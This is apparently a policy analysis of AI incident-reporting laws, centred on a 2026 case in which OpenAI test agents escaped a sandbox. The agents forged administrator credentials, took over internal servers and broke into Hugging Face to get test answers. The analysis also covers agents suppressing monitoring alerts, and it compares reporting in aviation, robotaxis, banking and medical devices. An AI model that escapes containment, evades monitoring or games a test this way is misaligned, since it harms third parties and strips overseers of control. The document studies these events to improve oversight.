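One company's report can affect its rivals. If a developer shows officials that its agents often try to escape their test environments, officials may impose stricter rules on every developer. Coglianese and colleagues therefore describe an industry's silence as a collective action problem. The firms all gain if none of them talks, but any firm can break the silence, and a regulator can look for the firm that would gain most from talking.

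They illustrate the problem with two firms. Each pair of numbers gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| What the firms do | Payoffs if the firms are alike | Payoffs if B can gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A discloses | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B discloses | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both disclose | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

If firms A and B are alike, each does best when both stay silent, though either would disclose if it expected the other to. If B can gain from disclosure, it earns more by disclosing whatever A does. A expects this and discloses too, because its payoff is then 4 instead of 0. A firm may even disclose because it wrongly suspects that its rival is about to.

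In the 1970s, makers of aerosol products opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, which damage the ozone layer, but S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. It had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so a ban would hurt its competitors more. Its announcement also showed the government that a ban was feasible.

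The AI disclosures of summer 2026 loosely fit the model, since Anthropic and Meta spoke up after OpenAI had made it harder for them to stay silent. But the two companies may instead have searched their records after reading about OpenAI's incident and found something new.

A regulator can also change the payoffs. If B would earn only 9 by speaking first, the regulator can make disclosure B's best choice by offering it something worth 2. Coglianese and colleagues point out that the reward can be small and informal, such as a prompt reply to a phone call, early news of the agency's plans or an invitation to an important meeting.

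Privacy makes such bargains easier because some companies punish rivals that talk to officials. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that competitors sometimes tried to hold up its construction projects after it had cooperated with regulators. Confidential conversations protect the source, and officials can learn from them what to demand formally. A tip from an insider led New York's attorney general to investigate illegal trading in mutual funds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then ordered the funds to hand over information.

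Full transparency therefore has drawbacks. Laws that open meetings and records to the public can let an industry see which company talked to officials. They also oblige agencies to publish information that officials could otherwise trade for something they need.

Officials who rely on private conversations with companies may come to serve them, a problem known as capture. Coglianese and colleagues answer that companies will supply information that helps them in public or in private, so only damaging information needs a private channel. Because officials deal with the same companies repeatedly, they can also punish a company they catch lying. And an agency must still justify a new rule in public with evidence a court can review. As further protection, Coglianese and colleagues suggest releasing records of these conversations after three to five years and auditing officials for abuses.

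This deals better with biased information than with favours. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that officials could design a rule to burden a cooperative company less, and they acknowledge that such deals may look no different from corruption. The danger seems greater in AI, where an agency would depend on a handful of companies for most of what it knew. Secrecy can also hurt the company that someone informs on, as it may have hurt Anthropic if Amazon's report did lead to the June export controls.

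### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

American aviation has the best-known system for protecting people who report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a similar accident there weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the country had no system for warning everyone else.

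The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from each report, then send the person who filed it a dated slip as proof of when the report arrived.

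The protection has two parts. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, perhaps from radar. If it does, it will record the violation but waive the fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
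- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

These conditions deal with the weakness of a full waiver in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Pilots who break a rule on purpose, or whom the FAA keeps catching, get no waiver.

The system has collected more than two million reports and in recent years has received roughly 100,000 a year. NASA uses them to send alerts about hazards such as confusing charts or badly marked runways, and researchers can search the anonymous versions.

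The reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. People choose whether to file them, and may do so more often after a well-publicised accident or when they fear a penalty. NASA does not verify most of them, and once it has removed the names, nobody can go back to the pilot with another question. A regulator could learn from such a system that AI agents sometimes switch off monitors, but not how often.

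Copying aviation's reporting system for AI would be difficult. A pilot's report is one of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that an anonymous report could still be easy to attribute. Pilots' own lives also depend on safe flying. The closest equivalent might be a reporting channel for engineers at AI companies, run by a body that cannot punish them or their employers.

The rule about inadvertent violations would also need rethinking. Developers almost never intend an agent to break out of a test, so nearly every such incident might qualify for protection. It would make more sense to ask whether the company's own decisions, such as running the test without a monitor, were inadvertent.

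### When a report becomes evidence

Holding a company liable for an incident conflicts with protecting its candid report from use in court. As Hoefer notes, a good report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers can use these details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can use them to prove a case.

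Hoefer cites a case from Anthropic's October disclosures, in which one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the company for a delay of about two months. A company that had kept quiet might have avoided the criticism. California's lawsuit over the July breach also relies partly on what the state says OpenAI admitted.

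The punitive damages Weil proposes would worsen the conflict. They would apply to contained accidents that could have become catastrophes, which are the near misses regulators most want to hear about. A developer that described such an accident frankly would be helping to prove that it owed the extra damages.

Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal promise that a firm which reports in good faith will face reduced penalties or none. Their version would protect companies from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". It would also let developers file some damaging information anonymously, but would keep penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would protect people who test a model without its developer's permission, but not a developer that reports its own failures.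 GovAI has called for ways to encourage candid and early reporting.

A narrow safe harbour for developers would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself in court, but would still let them sue over the incident and seek the logs and messages behind it. A broad one would protect the company from claims over anything it reported. Victims would then have to bear their own losses, and a developer could escape liability for a serious failure by reporting it. The narrow version is much easier to defend, but it offers the company less, because a report can still alert a victim who would otherwise never have known whom to sue.

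Confidentiality is not a full solution. The state laws exempt reports from public records requests, but that does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. And if a report did stay secret from everyone outside government, a company in Hugging Face's position might never learn who had attacked it.

Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by applying Kaplow and Shavell's discount to damages. Suppose an incident causes harm of 10, and a victim who receives no warning has a 20% chance of tracing it. A developer that promptly told the victim and the government would pay 10. A developer that hid the incident would pay 50 if someone found out, or 10 on average. The victim of a reported incident would receive full compensation, and the developer would have no financial reason to conceal it. Lawmakers could add the narrow safe harbour so that nobody could use a prompt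 report to seek damages greater than the harm.

The scheme depends on a reasonable chance of detection. If victims could trace only 1% of hidden incidents, the damages for concealment would have to be 1,000, which might be more than the developer could pay. The scheme would also leave a company's reputation unprotected and do little for near misses, which have no victim to compensate. Aviation's waiver, under which officials forgive a lapse if the company reports it quickly and did not cause it on purpose, is a better model for near misses.

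## Whether the new duties caught the breach of July 2026

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Regulators had a lot to learn from the breach, because an unreleased model had done something its developer did not expect and harmed another company. The public learned the main facts over the following months, but not through SB 53.

### What outsiders knew, and when

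Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a swarm of AI agents that had moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then used a model running on their own computers.

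Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but it was neither.

On 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable "pre-release" model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so that the test would measure their full ability. The models were working in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with approved programs and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get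 them.

This statement left large gaps. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details and that it was still unclear how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

On 28 July OpenAI added that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune.

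OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August and showed that the trouble had started by May. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet task it could not complete tried and failed to break out of its environment. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using an internal server as a message board and a route into the network. The staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic took the server offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

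In its July statement, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which suggested that the team had detected that attack. According to the technical report, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

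If that account is right, OpenAI's monitoring started the inquiry and Hugging Face's evidence helped to complete it. A reader of the July statement could easily have thought that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement", and the July statement was considerably longer than that, so an official reading a legally sufficient report might have been misled in the same way.

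### Three categories that need a casualty

Arnold and Llerena applied the state definition to the July 2026 breach and concluded that the laws arguably did not cover it. Three of the definition's four categories are easy to rule out.

OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents, which took credentials, data and code, but nobody was hurt. The breach therefore falls outside the categories for model weights and loss of control.

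The category for catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the breach. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes a model evading its developer's control and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the July agents did both. But the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

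The breach did count as an incident under other definitions. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classified it as an incident because it directly harmed property, though the monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views. The breach would also fit the federal guidance's definition of a control incident, since no one had told the agents to leave the sandbox.

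### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining category is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August report provides some of the missing facts.

| Condition | Facts that support it | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents forged an administrator's credentials and stored their own content under a trusted name in an OpenAI system | They fooled software, and may have been using any means available to finish the task |
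| Used to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents got round the limits on internet access | OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the test, so there was less monitoring to subvert |
| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking against assigned targets | OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was asking them to hack |
| In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called the breach unprecedented and said it showed that theoretical capabilities work in the real world | The financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt |

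The statute does not settle whether a model deceives a company by tricking its servers, and much depends on the answer. A forged credential is a false statement in a loose sense, and it worked because a computer accepted it as genuine. But a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that deception requires an attempt to mislead people, and that bypassing a security control is not enough.

The law also requires that the deception be directed at the developer. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate genuine damage from decoy activity, which suggests that the agents were trying to mislead someone, but Hugging Face was not the developer. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems may therefore fit the fourth category better than the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says some of those attacks played no part in the break-in, so they might count as a separate incident.

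Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy. They note that better hacking skills make an agent's mistakes more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models, and that the July breach fell far short of mass injury. But OpenAI's own description suggests the breach did show increased risk. Its August report called the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and a "critical shift in the security landscape".

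The statute also does not define a baseline for "increased". The breach clearly raised the risk compared with what people believed in June, but compared with what the models could already do then, it only revealed an existing risk.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law, according to Mission Local. His office receives the reports, so its opinion carries weight with developers deciding whether to file, but a court could disagree. Snow was also speaking 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report.

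Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, faulted Governor Newsom for not going with the original bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls around a model. The duty would have applied even if no one was hurt, and it did not require proof of deception.

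The reporting trigger in SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, fits the July facts much better, but a developer could still have disputed whether it applied. Its wording, "demonstrably increases the risk" of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, is close to the wording that causes the trouble in SB 53. The safety testing SB 1047 required might have mattered more than its reporting clause.

### Knowing the answer before filing the report

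The July breach supports Arnold and Llerena's criticism that the deception category is circular, because it shows how long a developer can take to find out whether an event qualifies.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. Had the breach been reportable, the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would have expired on 4 August. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after making the link, with help from the security company CrowdStrike and an outside assessment of the models' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. On 4 August OpenAI's lawyers could honestly have said that they did not yet know whether the agents had deceived anyone. SB 53 has no category for an event that might qualify, so a developer in that position could wait, citing uncertainty that is itself a reason to report the event.

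The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois should help a little, because developers there will not need to be certain. They will still need grounds to believe that every condition holds, including the one about catastrophic risk.

Any trigger requires some judgement from the developer, but some facts require much less of it than others. An engineer with the right logs can say within hours whether an agent reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed. The developer has to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, because logs don't record that.

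### Why legislators might keep the bar high

SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, and the July breach was minor by that standard. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and California already had laws on computer crime and data breaches. Legislators could reasonably decide that companies should report only emergencies to an emergency office and leave other intrusions to the police.

The size of the fine also favours a high bar. If 80 losses of control were reportable and a company filed nothing, its exposure could reach $80 million, or 16% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line. A cautious company would respond by reporting almost everything, which would add to the flood that sceptics fear. (Legislators could avoid this by attaching smaller fines to the wider categories.)

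Supporters of a high threshold for reporting can add that the public found out anyway. OpenAI disclosed its role eight days after the intrusion ended, within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed.

That last argument relies heavily on luck. Hugging Face, an AI company that uses AI to watch its own systems, noticed the breach, but other targets may not be so well defended. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI against five developers, lists an attempt by agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, citing press reports from late September for both. Neither case, as the complaint describes it, involved an injury or anything near $1 billion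 in damage, so a developer would again have had to report it only under the deception category, if at all.

OpenAI might have traced its agents to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had not disclosed the breach, because OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials during their own investigation. Nobody can check whether OpenAI would then have told the public.

### How the facts came out instead

Voluntary disclosure produced by far the most detail. OpenAI's August report contains the dates of the early warnings, an admission that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and an account of which safeguards were missing. A state reporting form would have required none of this. But OpenAI chose what to include and when to publish. It promised a report after three days of public pressure and published it a month later.

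The outside researchers gave the public a way to check that account. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved, and said that they would publish the terms and scope of their work and their findings. Mission Local credits OpenAI and a group of outside investigators with making the details public, and reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. But the developer decides whether to invite outside researchers, and a company with a more embarrassing incident could choose not to.

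The California Department of Justice acted on its own initiative. It served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. By the state's account, the subpoena yielded little that was new. Much of the opening narrative of the department's complaint, including the missed warnings in the weeks before the attack and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, matches what OpenAI had described in August.

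OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about at most roughly a third of them. Outsiders could not have worked out the total from OpenAI's publications, however detailed those were about the incidents they covered. To decide whether the July breach was a freak event or a routine failure, a regulator needs that total more than another account of the breach.

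OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general. If the case proceeds, the state can use discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, to seek the logs and messages it says it has not received.

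The complaint also cites an event that fits SB 53's deception category better than the July breach does. In early October, as Boone notes, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The category describes subverting a developer's monitoring, although a developer could still dispute that the agents used deception or that catastrophic risk had increased. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot tell from the state's files whether OpenAI submitted one.

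European law, at least as worded, covers the July breach more easily than American state law does. If the breach qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice, OpenAI had until 25 July to send the AI Office an initial report. That duty would probably have rested on the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, because the research model that did most of the damage was never going to be placed on the EU market. If GPT-5.6 Sol had not been involved, the AI Office might have had no right to a report on the research model, even though it was the most capable at hacking of the models involved.

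Any notice OpenAI gave the AI Office would have informed officials but not the public. An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, also normally stays confidential until the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement. Confidential notices and inquiries can still be valuable, because an agency that knows what to ask for can get more from a subpoena than California says it got.

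California does not have to publish the number of reports it has received under SB 53 until its first annual report, due from 1 January 2027. The number will be hard to interpret by itself. Zero reports in a year when one developer acknowledged more than 80 losses of control would be strong evidence that the reporting trigger is too narrow. If there were three or four, it could mean that developers interpret the deception category broadly, or that events not publicly known met the test.

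### What would show that a wider trigger works

Suppose a law had required developers to report whenever an agent left its test environment or took control of a system without permission. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of such behaviour at least three times before the agents entered Hugging Face. The table counts each deadline from the day staff noticed the signs, using the two reporting periods in existing state laws.

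| When staff noticed | What they saw | Report due in 72 hours | Report due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Agents probing the research network from the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents in administrator-level control of an internal server | 8 July | 20 July |
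| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

With a 72-hour deadline, officials would have had three reports before the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. With a 15-day deadline, they would have had one, and the second would have arrived while the agents were inside. The deadline therefore matters about as much as the definition. California's November recommendations to expand incident reporting would achieve less if the state kept the 15-day deadline.

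Three reports might well have prevented nothing. The Office of Emergency Services had no power to stop the tests, and each report might have been a few lines about a server that OpenAI was already repairing. The reports would more likely have helped inside the company. Somebody senior would probably have had to approve a filing to the state, and the leaders who handled the July outage might then have learned about the message board that the staff on call had seen in June.

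Legislators who widen the trigger could check afterwards whether it works. The simplest way is to see, for each incident that becomes public, whether the developer reported it to the state before the victim, a journalist or an outside researcher revealed it. If reports usually arrive second, the new trigger is mostly giving the state information that is already public. Officials could also compare a developer's reports with its logs in a few randomly chosen weeks. In November, the figure was 27 in what OpenAI had published and more than 80 in what it had told the state. If the law works, the equivalent gap between reports and logs should be close to zero.

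A fall in the number of reports could mean that agents are behaving better or that developers have stopped looking for problems. Officials could tell which by tracking the incidents that victims and researchers discover on their own. If those hold steady while developers' reports decline, the sceptics are right that the duty discourages testing.

The best evidence that mandatory reporting works would be a report that led someone to act differently. The agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox through a software product made by another company, JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July about the flaw behind the earlier takeover. An agency that received the same news could have warned other developers using that product for the same purpose. If a year of wider reporting leads to no such warnings, follow-up questions to developers or rule changes, officials will have gained little except more documents.

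## What reporting duties did in other industries

California's SB 53 is less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet of how AI developers behave when they have to report on themselves. Supporters of reporting often cite aviation, but pilots file the protected reports that NASA collects voluntarily. Carmakers, banks, device makers and chemical companies have had to report, some of them for decades, and researchers and prosecutors have checked their reports.

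### Crashes of self-driving cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, describes the rules in force in 2023. A company had to report a crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day. The form called for a written account of events before, during and after the crash.

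On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its one-day report on time, but neither that report nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, a month after the crash. In findings that Cruise published in January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees had already heard about the dragging when the company briefed officials on 3 October.

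NHTSA had the facts anyway, because Cruise gave it the video. Technical problems stopped the crucial part from playing during a call that morning, but Cruise sent a copy the same day, before it filed the written report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took longer to find out. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage its staff saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop, and they learned of the rest from another government agency. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA. The DMV asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

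A third regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), heard about the crash by phone. Cruise's caller said the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, according to a staff declaration (CPUC, 2023). The account contained nothing false but left out what the car did next.

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million and the utilities commission $112,500. The commission's fine was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise had to stop its commercial service in California, paused its cars across the country, and lost its chief executive and several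 other leaders. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, but it blamed cost and competition, so the omission may have been only part of the reason.

Findings about whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone differ between its oral briefings and its written report. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive in the oral briefings, where staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself". Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. The criminal charge concerned the written report, and prosecutors say the company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern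 District of California).

A review of Cruise's earlier reports found four more that needed extra detail about how the automated system had behaved. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Nobody had been looking for problems in those reports until the San Francisco crash raised doubts about Cruise's candour.

The order has also given NHTSA useful leads. In October 2024 the agency began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after companies reported four crashes in which a car with its self-driving software on had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare or fog reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. Without a central file, the agency could easily have missed four crashes scattered across the country.

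NHTSA later opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) cites numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, although the order generally required them within one or five days of the company receiving notice. According to Claims Journal (2025), NHTSA attributed the delays to a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

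A June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, describes a gap in Tesla's crash figures. The figures depend on cars sending data automatically, and a car sends nothing if the crash destroys its transmitter. The worst crashes can therefore be the most likely to be missing. An AI developer that relied on an agent's own records would have the same problem if the agent could switch off the recording.

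Markey and Blumenthal also complain that the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Without mileage, the reports cannot show whether a company with 50 crashes is safer or more dangerous than one with ten. NHTSA did obtain this information from Cruise as part of the company's punishment. For at least two years, Cruise had to report its mileage by postal code every 90 days, along with software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its own safety. The state AI laws have the same gap. They require companies to report incidents, but not how many hours agents worked or how many tests were run.

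NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some driver-assistance crashes in which the main consequence was a tow. Advisers to the incoming administration had reportedly wanted to scrap the order. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep it but said the changes did little to address underreporting.

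The most useful lesson for AI from the Cruise case is that officials learned what happened from the video, not from Cruise's narrative. The state AI forms require only a short statement, the part of the record that Cruise got wrong. Requiring the underlying logs would let officials check the statement, but it would also give them much more work. Cruise's full video lasted 45 seconds, while the log of the Hugging Face breach contained thousands of events.

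### Banks that grade their own loans

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses on their loans. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed, so it had a reason to underestimate the risk.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, separates optimism from honest error by comparing loans within the same bank. German banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model. For several years, a single bank could have some loans whose estimates affected its capital requirements and others, still under the old fixed rules, whose estimates did not. Both groups went through the same recession, so honest errors should have been similar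 in both.

Leitner and Yilmaz's summary of the study says that banks gave lower default estimates for loans under the new system, yet those loans defaulted more often. Behn, Haselmann and Vig put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would mean 50 to 100 more defaults than the bank had told its supervisor to expect.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they described as safer. On average, a lender that believed its own estimates would have had no reason to do that, which suggests that loan officers knew more about the risk than the regulatory models showed.

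In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company under one agreement. Each bank separately estimates the company's chance of default. The company has only one true chance of default, so differences between the estimates must come from the banks. Some differences are innocent, because competent analysts can disagree about a company, but innocent differences should not depend on how badly a bank needs capital.

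Large American banks with less capital reported lower chances of default for the same borrowers than better-capitalized banks did. The difference reached one percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%, or from 9% to about 12%, without the bank raising any capital. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which is further evidence that the banks left out things they knew.

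Regulators eventually limited how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Under a 2017 international agreement, the total risk figure used to set that requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. A bank's models may still underestimate its risk, but estimates below that floor do not reduce the requirement any further.

Frontier developers resemble these banks in that they assess their own models, and the results determine which safeguards their frameworks require. A regulator could copy the 2017 remedy by setting a minimum level of security that no internal assessment could reduce.

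Copying the research would be harder because loans default often enough for researchers to compare forecasts with results, whereas the catastrophes that AI developers try to forecast have not happened. The syndicated-loan method looks more promising. An agency could ask several developers to test the same openly available model for a capability such as hacking, and compare their scores. A developer that found much less than its rivals would need to explain the difference. However, developers would know that officials were watching the test, so they might work harder on it than they did when testing their own models.

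### Late reports on medical devices

Device makers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if they happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. The deadline is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

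*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. It compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
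| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

Most companies seem to have met the deadline, but two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. An agency can inspect three companies, so the problem looks more manageable than it does from the totals alone.

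These figures probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. Manufacturers supply the date they learned of an event, and events they never reported do not appear. A report filed on time can also be in the wrong category. Lalani and colleagues (2021) estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the FDA's database classified more than 30,000 reports in which a patient had died as injuries, malfunctions or something else. Reviewers who used the categories to prioritize deaths would have missed these reports.

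Philips's breathing machines suggest how much mandatory reports can miss. Between 2011 and April 2021, the company sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the breakdown of foam inside the machines, and none described an injury or death. After the company recalled the machines in 2021, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 of deaths. Publicity explains some of the increase, because patients and lawyers file reports after a recall, and a report does not prove that the foam caused the harm. Even so, the 30 earlier reports gave the agency very little idea of what users would later describe.

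For about two decades, the FDA let some device manufacturers file summaries of known problems outside its public database, so the agency had information that outsiders did not. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers, while companies had reported nearly 10,000 malfunctions through the other channel. Surgeons who searched the public records were badly misled. After Kaiser Health News exposed the arrangement in 2019, the FDA ended it, released millions of old reports, and later tightened the rules on staplers.

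The AI laws keep incident reports confidential, so they could recreate the stapler problem. A state office could know about a common failure while the hospitals and banks that use AI agents do not. The lateness study would also be hard to repeat in California, because the law requires a developer to report the date of an incident but not the date the developer discovered it. Collecting the discovery date would add one line to the form.

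Medical regulators also receive reports from people other than manufacturers, an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack. Hospitals must report device-related deaths, and patients and doctors can report anything they like. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a similar mixture for AI, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users and the companies that build on their models. That would help with released models, but only the developer and its employees can report what happens inside the company.

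### Chemical hazards and a paid amnesty

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a chemical company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company initially decides whether information meets that standard. Of the five duties, this is the closest to Arnold and Llerena's proposal to base the trigger for AI reporting on what an event reveals about risk.

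By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding back many studies, so it offered them a deal called the Compliance Audit Program. A company that searched its own files and handed over the studies it should have reported would pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for most others, up to $1 million in total. Companies that stayed out risked much larger fines if the EPA caught them.

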